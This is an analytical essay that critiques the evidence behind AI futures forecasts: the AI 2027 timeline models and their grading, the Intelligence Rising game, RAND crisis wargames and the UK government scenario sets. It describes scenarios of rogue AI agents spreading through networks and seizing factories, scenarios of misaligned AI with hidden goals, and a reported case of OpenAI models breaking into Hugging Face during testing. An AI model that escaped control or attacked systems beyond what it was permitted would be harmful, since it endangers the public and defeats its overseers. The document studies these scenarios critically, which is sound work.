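The project offers $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project announced a joint statement on the common ground between AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts much slower change. The main technical dispute is about the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive.

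AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could do the work of a top engineer. The other estimated when AI would max out a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. The first method's result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long on an exponential curve, but on a superexponential curve of the kind the forecast used, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

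Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take 26 months, compared with 40 if every doubling took four months. Twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold increase, take 35 months instead of 80, and the time horizon becomes infinite at 40 months.

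Critics objected that there was little evidence for this shape, even though it strongly affected the answer. The shape also makes the starting measurement matter little. In the example, if today's AI had a time horizon a thousand times shorter than METR found, a target that was ten doublings away would arrive only nine months later, compared with 40 months later on the exponential curve. A forecast like this can therefore cite METR's data even though its answer comes mostly from an assumption about the curve.

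Lifland revised the model in response, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. He still defends a superexponential curve. He told AXRP that if AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, which cannot happen on an exponential curve. He also thinks that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 500 years requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. He set the rate of acceleration mostly from such intuitions, which he wrote down before seeing what they implied, and partly by fitting past data. The original model gave a superexponential curve a 45% probability, and his version of the newer model gives it 90%.

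The argument about infinity is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a date. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Lifland that a curve that must go to infinity at some point could do so in 2027 or 2053. Lifland agreed that this was perhaps the biggest limitation of the method. People also disagree widely about how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers.

The project replaced the model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before then. This change was much larger than the first correction. It supports the critics' view that the original model was fragile, but not necessarily the view that progress will be slow.

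### How the predictions have fared

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the speed AI 2027 predicted. Weighting all 15 predictions equally raises the figure to 75%, partly because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. One exception was the top American company's lead, which was at most two months instead of the predicted three to nine.

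They also corrected an error in a graph they had shared with the scenario. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the speed shown on that graph, but at 104% of the speed in a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The same data could therefore make progress look far behind the forecast or almost exactly on pace.

The grading provides a little evidence on whether forecasting errors are correlated. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on a well-known test of fixing software problems, but the best score was 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey predicted 88% for the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Both groups guessed too low on revenue. Their errors went in the same direction on both questions, but two questions are far too few to estimate r. The groups are also connected. AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, ran the survey, and Epoch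 AI collaborated with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project on *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis of the answers.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI, although the group suspects it chose a poor survey question to measure this. It also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. The predictions about politics and public opinion were less accurate than those about computing power, probably because the group had trends in computing power to extend.

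*AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone unaffiliated with the project, also scores the scenario's predictions. It uses the project's own grading and METR's data as reference points, so agreement between the two scorecards is only a partial check.

The August update illustrates the problem with counting agreement as evidence. The project estimated when AI would automate coding in three ways, using time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three and fed them into the same larger model. They acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of one method before setting its parameters.

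Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. If METR is right, the three methods had agreed on dates that were too late. By this measure, AI progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and all the authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

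They name METR's report as the largest reason for the change. Its estimate was uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects other reactions to the same report, including new predictions from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and notes that many people are sceptical. The people who shortened their timelines may each have had other reasons too, but if METR has overestimated how fast Anthropic is moving, their predictions will all tend to be too early.

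## Intelligence Rising: 43 games and three facilitators

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, is a better candidate for a second source because it began almost eight years before *AI 2027* came out and its main designers are different people. In July 2017, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) joined a three-person role-play about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin kept developing the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, at first as a free-form game in which players chose their own roles. It became a game with set teams and rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019.

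### How a game works

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, typically Alphabet and Tencent. Intelligence Rising's slides for new players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe four to six rounds, each lasting about half an hour and covering two years. In each round, a team takes two actions, such as drafting a law, moving troops or hacking a rival, and at least one of them must be public. It must also assign all its AI researchers to projects. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and then the facilitator rolls dice to decide what happens.

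Research follows a fixed technology tree, in which each advance unlocks the next. The tree has one branch for language and another for systems that learn by trial and error. At the top are two kinds of "radically transformative" AI: AGI that pursues its own goals, and a collection of specialised services that together are about as capable. Players influence how fast they advance and by which route, but they can't discover that radically transformative AI is unachievable.

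A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI. It also wins if its military strength, influence, cyber power or budget stays three points ahead of the next highest team's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to. Avin and colleagues explained that this made the game more dramatic and kept its politics recognisable, since players can't realistically act as a president in 2100. The faster pace later proved more accurate than the designers' forecasts, but rising capability is still an assumption built into the game.

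Most decisions in a game are open-ended, so the facilitator has a lot of influence. Avin and colleagues report that outcomes in the free-form version depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning that person's picture of how AI and politics work. The later rules narrowed the facilitator's discretion, but facilitators still differed over what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company, and over how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be, which often decides whether the game ends well. Military wargames sometimes have separate adjudicators make such rulings to keep them objective.

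### What three people remembered

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the main findings from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin facilitated 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. In 33 of the games, one of the three facilitated alone. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the study.

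Facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game, describing what happened and rating the prominence of eleven themes. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated and who later led the Delphi study of 272 experts, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then worked alone to write answers to three questions, including which storylines, strategies and player behaviours kept recurring. The three facilitators then met, put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted the notes into groups and agreed on labels. This produced twelve clusters of recurring storylines.

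Having the facilitators write before they talked was a good precaution, but the study presents only the merged clusters, so readers can't see which storylines all three had listed separately and which came from one person. It also gives almost no counts, describing events as happening "often" or "in quite a few games", and it omits the theme ratings from the 17 forms. For the other 26 games, the facilitators relied on memories up to four years old, helped in some cases by a report they had written for the client. People remember dramatic events, such as a nuclear exchange, better than uneventful ones.

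Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that regular exchange between the facilitators "makes their reflections not independent of each other", and that as designers and facilitators they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also mention that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. If the correlation between their errors is between 0.5 and 0.8, three such observers provide only as much information as 1.2 to 1.5 independent ones. Playing 43 games doesn't solve this, because it averages out lucky dice and unusual players but every game has the same technology tree.

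### Who played

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and are often very concerned about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups that had heard about the game by word of mouth, including seven think tanks or charities, four AI companies and two insurers. Twenty-one games were in the UK, eight were online and none were in China.

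In at least ten of the 43 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. Only four games may have had no expert.

There is a good case for using expert players. Avin and colleagues found that many people have some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but far fewer know this about the head of an AI laboratory. Beginners also struggled with the number of research options, and some picked at random. An expert is more likely to try what a real company would try, and to notice when the facilitator's account of the world makes no sense.

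But experts have also read the literature. Someone who has spent a year reading that AI companies will race may race because the role seems to call for it, and the game then repeats a claim from a shared source instead of testing it. Axios reported in March 2025 that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but many of the players probably felt that alarm before they arrived.

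The findings about American elections show how much the choice of players can matter. Every two rounds, the facilitator rolls dice to decide a US election, taking circumstances into account. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damages trust and tends to end badly for the world, while China acts more consistently to reduce the danger. They also found that even American players were bad at switching between presidents of different parties, and that many players, most of them from the US and Europe, were less comfortable in Chinese roles. These results may reflect how the players see Republicans and the Chinese government more than what either would do.

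### Rules, facilitators or players?

Slow governments are the clearest case of a built-in assumption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. A government also has only two actions every two years. It isn't surprising that global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, often drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

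The players did contribute to this. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were close to transformative AI, and many struggled to think of inventive regulation. A real president has staff to do this. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree", a menu of policies from AI governance research. Comparing games with and without it would help show whether governments reacted late for lack of ideas or lack of actions, but the study excludes the games that used it.

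**Races** also result in large part from the rules. Teams can't leave their researchers idle, and a team that safely builds transformative AI wins the game. Companies usually neglected safety until near the end, regardless of what they had told governments. Some games included a pause earlier on, and those tended to end better. But no team that was ready to deploy transformative AI chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game.

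The scoring considerably weakens this as evidence about people, even though many of these players cared about AI safety. Suppose a rival will deploy next round with a 90% chance of being safe, and your team could deploy now with a 30% chance. If you wait, there is a 10% risk of disaster and you almost certainly lose. Deploying raises that risk to 70% but gives you a 30% chance of winning, so a player who wants to win should deploy. The scoring treats a rival's safe AI as being as bad for you as a global catastrophe, but a real government presumably would not.

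Some evidence suggests that the scoring isn't the whole explanation. In almost all games of an earlier version, before the designers had formalised the victory conditions, Avin and colleagues saw players pursue ever more advanced AI, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. That version also had a technology tree and the same designers, so this is only a partial check.

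**Theft of models** comes more from the players. Stealing a model's weights or design secrets was among the most common events. The *AI 2027* game opens with a theft, but in this game a team has to decide to steal and then succeed. Espionage also came up in the free-form games, which had no cyber score to encourage it. This gives reasonable support to the idea that people in these roles will think of theft. But how often theft works depends on dice, cyber scores and a technology tree that includes automated hacking tools. The facilitators also noticed that teams could build up cyber power in secret, while military power was visible to everyone.

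Players formed national blocs without being told to. The Chinese government and Tencent teams spent most of their turns around the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with Washington, but they deceived it more often and wanted favours in return. These alliances were the obvious ones, though, in a game with two countries and one company from each, where there was no European government to court and no company had divided loyalties. In the earlier version, Avin and colleagues saw various other coalitions hold together, including alliances between governments.

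One detail of this storyline comes directly from the facilitators. The study reports that full nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West. When an American team tried it, the facilitator required extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. That may well be realistic, but any realism comes from the facilitator's knowledge of American politics, not from the games.

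The finding of **hard cooperation** reflects both players' choices and the way the game was run. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one cheated. This can happen even when each party is likely to comply. If four parties each independently comply 80% of the time, at least one will cheat in 59% of games. Asking in secret may also prompt cheating by players who hadn't considered it.

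The facilitators conclude that good outcomes almost always need coordination between rivals, but they also decide what counts as a good outcome and how hard safety is to achieve. Even when everyone honours an agreement, a dice roll typically determines whether the AI is safe. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy would set different odds, and might find that cooperation matters much less.

The storyline with **several simultaneous winners** fits least well with the other exercises. In *AI 2027*, one American company leads and the story depends on what it does. In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reaches transformative AI in the final round. Each then rolls separately for safety, and a single failure leads to a bad ending. If three systems each have a 70% chance of being safe, all three will be safe only 34% of the time.

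This disagreement is useful because a game that merely repeated the single-leader story would not have produced it. But the rules explain part of it. Each round lasts two years, so a company that is six months ahead may finish in the same round as its rival. The fictional American lead of three to nine months in *AI 2027* would often not show up in rounds that long. Facilitators also sometimes announced that somebody outside the game had made a key breakthrough, which let several teams catch up at once. A version with three-month rounds would be a much better test of whether the leader keeps its lead.

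### Newer versions and the missing evaluation

The journal *Futures* published the study as *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). It draws on the same 43 games and the same three facilitators, so the two versions are one source. The game has changed since. By March 2025, according to Axios, teams could play OpenAI or DeepSeek. This partly addresses a limitation that Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged, which is that the game focused on tech giants while young companies had been producing the best AI.

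Intelligence Rising also has descendants. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages it, has presented a simulation called Science 2030 with Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes the simulation as a way to test the next five years of AI for science. A hobbyist version, *AGI development role playing game*, keeps the two governments, Tencent and Alphabet, and adds a team for the AI alignment community. If this version produced the same race, that would hardly be independent confirmation. The documentary *Intelligence Rising* (2026) shares the Cambridge game's name, but British Council (2026) credits the wargame in it to Marc Warner, the head of an AI company.

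A separate evaluation, which the journal version still described as forthcoming, uses surveys and interviews to measure how the game affects players. It could show whether players change their minds, but not whether their new views are more accurate. The facilitators have the impression that players' beliefs can change a lot. This is partly intended, since CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" as one of the game's purposes, especially for policy teams in government and business.

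This makes Intelligence Rising a possible common source for other exercises. Its players have included staff at AI companies and think tanks, and some of them may since have written scenarios or advised people who do. To judge how independent a new scenario is, researchers should ask its writers which games they have played.

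## RAND's crisis games and the recurring cyberattack

RAND's "Day After" games start with a crisis already under way, whereas players in Intelligence Rising can provoke a crisis or avoid one. Ten to sixteen people typically play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on what has happened, and a facilitator leads them through their objectives and options. In the second of the two turns, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group has to advise the president again. The game takes two hours, and players don't have to prepare.

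The games are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise looks much like the present. Afterwards, RAND analysts identify from the notes the judgments that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or response plans, they wished someone had written in advance.

Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to handle mainly by making policy beforehand, so US policy will probably develop in response to crises. That may well be right, but it is an assumption built into the games. Players who arrive after the attack can't act early, so these games can't be evidence that governments react late.

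### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency script, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries suffer similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

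Four groups played the script over two months from spring 2025.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

RAND counted only 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. It first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy or might have to respond to AGI, then added others whom invitees and its own AI experts recommended, so it chose some players through existing networks.

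Junior analysts filled nine of the twelve places in the third run, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. That difference makes the two runs useful to compare, but Smith and colleagues pool their findings and never attribute one to a particular run, so the comparison only works for findings reported from all four. Both groups must have debated who was behind the attack, worried about further attacks, looked for ways to shut down vulnerable machines, and tried to counterattack once they knew about the AI. Both also wanted international cooperation, including with China. This is some evidence that the main concerns don't depend on having worked in government.

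The pooled findings don't show that officials and analysts gave the same advice. The findings would look the same even if, for example, the officials had been much more willing to blame China. Players in two of the runs discussed how the public would react, and players in one pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks they needed for their response. Readers can't tell whether officials or analysts raised these points.

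Four runs is also a small number. If only 47% of all possible groups would raise some issue, four groups in a row would still raise it about 5% of the time. The runs also differed slightly, because the designers used earlier runs to make small changes to the script and the options "to help sharpen the discussion". They don't list the changes, but if the changes sharpened the questions that the first group had argued about, later groups would have been more likely to argue about them too.

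### What the script fixed and what the players added

The designers wrote the cyberattack and the loss of control into the scenario, so neither is a finding. They also partly built in the players' interest in attribution (working out who was responsible), because they withheld the culprit in the first turn and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty. RAND's outline of that turn also has the government considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems, so it isn't surprising that every group discussed a shutdown.

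The reasons attribution mattered so much came from the players themselves. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

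The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Some players wanted the public to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

These findings are useful for understanding what officials might face if such an attack happened. More runs would make them firmer but, as with the theft that opens the *AI 2027* game, could not show how likely the attack is. The players would have the same discussion whether its true chance was one in ten or one in ten thousand, so RAND's hundreds of simulations are not evidence that a crisis is coming. Girven describes the games' aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and says their data are about how people reason.

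### The same format with other crises

RAND's scripts don't all involve a cyberattack. In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The same script thus led to opposite recommendations depending on what the players already feared, so a different group of players could have changed which recommendation was more popular.

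Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten runs with 119 participants. In this scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create, causing a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

The largest of these published syntheses, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026), combines 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers, and Sytsma and colleagues conclude that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. The games were about AI disrupting the economy, so it is unsurprising that players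 focused on jobs rather than on measures such as virus surveillance.

Across the four reports, players' main demands tend to follow from the scripted crisis. A demand that recurs across different crises is better evidence. The strongest candidate is the demand for governments to have their own experts who can judge what AI systems can do. Players in Two Moonshots wanted to check the technical claims of China and the American company, and players in Robot Insurgency wanted to analyse the rogue AI quickly.

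European officials reached a similar view. Shamir and colleagues ran one session each for Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers in each. In the game, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the attacks. The officials found they had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT without its developer's help.

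This is a reasonable lesson to draw from games with different countries and crises. But RAND analysts look for missing capabilities in every American game, and few officials would say their government has enough experts. Gregory Smith also co-wrote all four American reports, so they are not four independent interpretations of what players said.

The European sessions also provide a rough check on attribution. The officials debated when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, whether to act against a company their own government had funded, and which allies to trust with intelligence. Shamir and colleagues do not list attribution among the main issues. That fits the idea that attribution dominated Robot Insurgency because its designers hid the culprit, although the players and their governments were also different.

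The European games drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and are also linked to it through its chair, Yoshua Bengio. RAND Europe developed the games with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. CFG, whose scenarios also feature a wave of automated hacking, hosts RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* on its website, so the two organisations have some contact.

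### Who paid for the games

Smith and colleagues disclose that RAND paid for Robot Insurgency with income from its operations and gifts from supporters. They name eight donors who made or recommended gifts, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are roughly one source of money, since Open Philanthropy has long advised Good Ventures on its grants. RAND initiated the research and states that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

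No evidence contradicts that statement, but funding can also affect which topics get studied. Donors who worry about losing control of AI can support people who already want to study it. That would produce more exercises about loss of control without donors needing to interfere with the findings. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded CSER, where Avin worked on Intelligence Rising. This is a possible link between the two sets of games, though a much weaker one than a shared author or script.

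In the economic synthesis, Sytsma and colleagues instead credit RAND's own resources, including operating income, unrestricted gifts and its long-term investment fund, and name no donors. Unrestricted gifts could come from some of the same people, so this doesn't establish that the money was independent. Even if it did, comparing the two reports wouldn't show an effect of funding, because the players faced different crises.

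### Why so often a cyberattack?

Organisers with quite different jobs have chosen a cyberattack as their scenario. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes US officials and companies rehearsing one that June. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, prepared another for the AI Action Summit in February 2025, as its *AI & Cyber* (2025) shows. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since rehearsing cyberattacks is part of a cybersecurity agency's job.

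The exercises also agree less than the shared word "cyberattack" suggests, because AI plays a different role in each. In the 2024 American exercise, the attackers targeted an AI system. In RAND Europe's games, criminals used AI as a tool, and in Robot Insurgency the AI acted on its own. Evidence that criminals use AI to steal data supports RAND Europe's scenario much more than it supports Robot Insurgency's.

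Smith and colleagues say they chose AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control because people "regularly discussed" them as major national security risks, which makes the existing discussion a common source. They also argue that a rogue AI would exist on computers and would have to act through networks, at least at first. Other designers could have reached that argument independently. It is a good reason to expect that a rogue AI would cause a cyber incident, but not that a rogue AI will emerge.

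Once a threat is on the standard list, it tends to stay there. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND report, recommends that policymakers keep wargaming such scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an older example of how a list can distort planning. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the US government used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed its list of needed capabilities towards terrorism.

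Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing scenarios from a fixed grid instead. For each type of threat, the grid has eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. This would stop designers from writing the same cyberattack eight times. But the four threat types, one of which is cyber, come from the existing literature, so the grid can't show whether cyber deserves a quarter of the scenarios.

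The AI companies now rehearse this crisis too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

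This planning starts from the attack and mainly involves briefing members of Congress. According to Curi, the executives know that regulation can't pass now and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the attack. The rehearsals add little evidence that an attack is coming beyond what the executives already believed. Those beliefs could be informative, because the companies see their own unreleased models and how customers misuse the released ones. But the companies also have a commercial interest in what Congress does.

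Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that the companies are replaying a script that has circulated in American cybersecurity policy for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. He traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and to RAND, which turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s. In the scenario of a 1996 RAND study, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Lawson points out that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the current war.

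RAND confirms part of this history by crediting the older "Day After" method in its own reports. Lawson accepts that planning matters and that some wargames are careful research. He rightly objects to treating a scenario as evidence just because serious people are worried about it. But the age of a script only explains why people keep using it, and doesn't make the next attack less likely.

The poor record of past warnings is more relevant. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If the past thirty years brought no attack on the scale these exercises describe, the rule would put the chance of one next year at 1 in 32, or about 3%. This estimate assumes that next year will be like the last thirty, and people who worry about AI deny that.

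In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) accepts that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects people predicted, but he gives a reason to think AI could change this. Attackers struggled to foresee what their operations would do, to work within complex secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. AI agents mainly ease the shortage of experts, which Sulmeyer considers the most important limit, so the new warnings might prove right even though the old ones were wrong. RAND published the paper, however, so it isn't an outside check on RAND's choice of crisis.

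Events in 2026 support him on capability. By April, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In July, OpenAI models in a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sources quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) said the attack took hours where a human hacker would have needed weeks, and that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI. The researchers had turned off the models' safeguards, and defenders already have tools against many of the tactics. Even so, AI agents attacked an outside company without their developer intending it, which is closer to Robot Insurgency than anything its designers could have cited in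 2025.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the following month, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. The number of signatures adds little evidence, because the companies were reacting to many of the same events. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) noted that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced models, including the one at Hugging Face.

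There is much less evidence on harm. Paris Peace Forum (2026) argued in a white paper that policymakers can now assume attackers use AI, but that how much it adds to their abilities, and with what effects, remains poorly documented. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, which Curi also describes, one hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The alleged theft is serious, but far less so than cutting off a country's power and water.

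The dates help separate the two explanations. The American, French and RAND designers chose their cyberattacks between 2024 and spring 2025, so they can't have based them on these incidents, which all came later. Earlier evidence may have played a part, but the standard list of threats probably mattered more. The events of 2026 make their choice look better in hindsight. The companies' rehearsals are harder to classify, because by October the executives had both the familiar scenario and new evidence from their own models.

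Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. Unlike most of the scenarios, this forecast has a deadline. But it doesn't define "major", so people who had predicted a blackout could count a large bank theft as a success.

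## Scenario sets from the UK government, the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

RAND's designers chose a cyberattack partly because people were already talking about one. Scenario writers can choose their futures more systematically with morphological analysis. A team lists several uncertainties, gives each a few possible values, combines the values in every possible way, and discards the combinations it judges implausible. This makes the team consider futures it might not otherwise have thought of, but its judgments about plausibility still determine which futures readers see.

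### How 32 futures became five

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method to prepare for an international AI safety summit that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five uncertainties about the most advanced AI: how capable it will be, who will own and have access to it, how safe it will be, how much people will use it, and how well countries will cooperate.

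The Government Office for Science explains in its 2026 update that the team picked two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent or implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

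A few opinions can rule out most of the combinations in this process. If a team decides that AI can't be both unsafe and widely used, that rule alone removes eight of the 32 combinations. Four such rules can cut the 32 to 13.

The vote selected scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. Two of the five winners had the highest capability score, but that 40% share is not the experts' estimate of the chance of such advanced AI. They could have thought it very unlikely and still voted for both scenarios, since a government has good reason to prepare for an unlikely disaster.

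GO-Science also made two decisions that votes could not change. It assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies, so that departments could use the scenarios to test their own, and it left out any future that was "largely benign or favourable". GO-Science explains that most of the experts it consulted thought policy would be necessary to manage the risks. This is a sensible way to build a stress test, but it means the five difficult futures can't support the view that AI will cause serious problems without intervention, because GO-Science chose them partly on the basis of that view.

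The same choice may have affected what GO-Science learned from the public. A research company discussed the five scenarios, which all contained serious problems, with members of the public. Participants thought safety mattered more than capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. They might have responded this way anyway, since most British people support regulating AI.

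### What changed in 2026

The 2026 update largely keeps the old framework. The team added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, renamed some of the others and rewrote all the evidence and stories. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the update doesn't describe any new pruning or vote to narrow them down, and four of its five scenarios are based directly on scenarios in the 2023 set. Agreement between the two British sets is therefore little stronger as evidence than one set alone.

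The remaining scenario, Augmented Growth, is new. In it, the economy booms while most people keep their jobs. The office added it to balance the risks with more opportunities. To make room, the office merged two of the 2023 scenarios, which it said overlapped. Both had the highest capability score, but one scored 1 out of 5 for safety and the other 4. The merged scenario, Take-Off, scores 1 for safety.

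In the 2023 scenarios, extremely capable AI could be fairly safe or very unsafe. In the 2026 update, it appears in only one scenario, which also includes hidden goals and an arms race. Someone who read only the update could easily conclude that British experts had come to see very fast progress and misaligned AI as inseparable, when the office had just combined two stories.

The scenarios in the British update only partly support the recurring claim that good outcomes need countries to work together, although its headline findings suggest more uniform support. Augmented Growth fits the claim, with the highest scores for both security and cooperation. But Transformation Economy scores 4 for security and only 1 for cooperation. Its AI systems generally do what their operators intend even though countries barely cooperate, and the harm comes mostly from unemployment and from profits flowing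 overseas.

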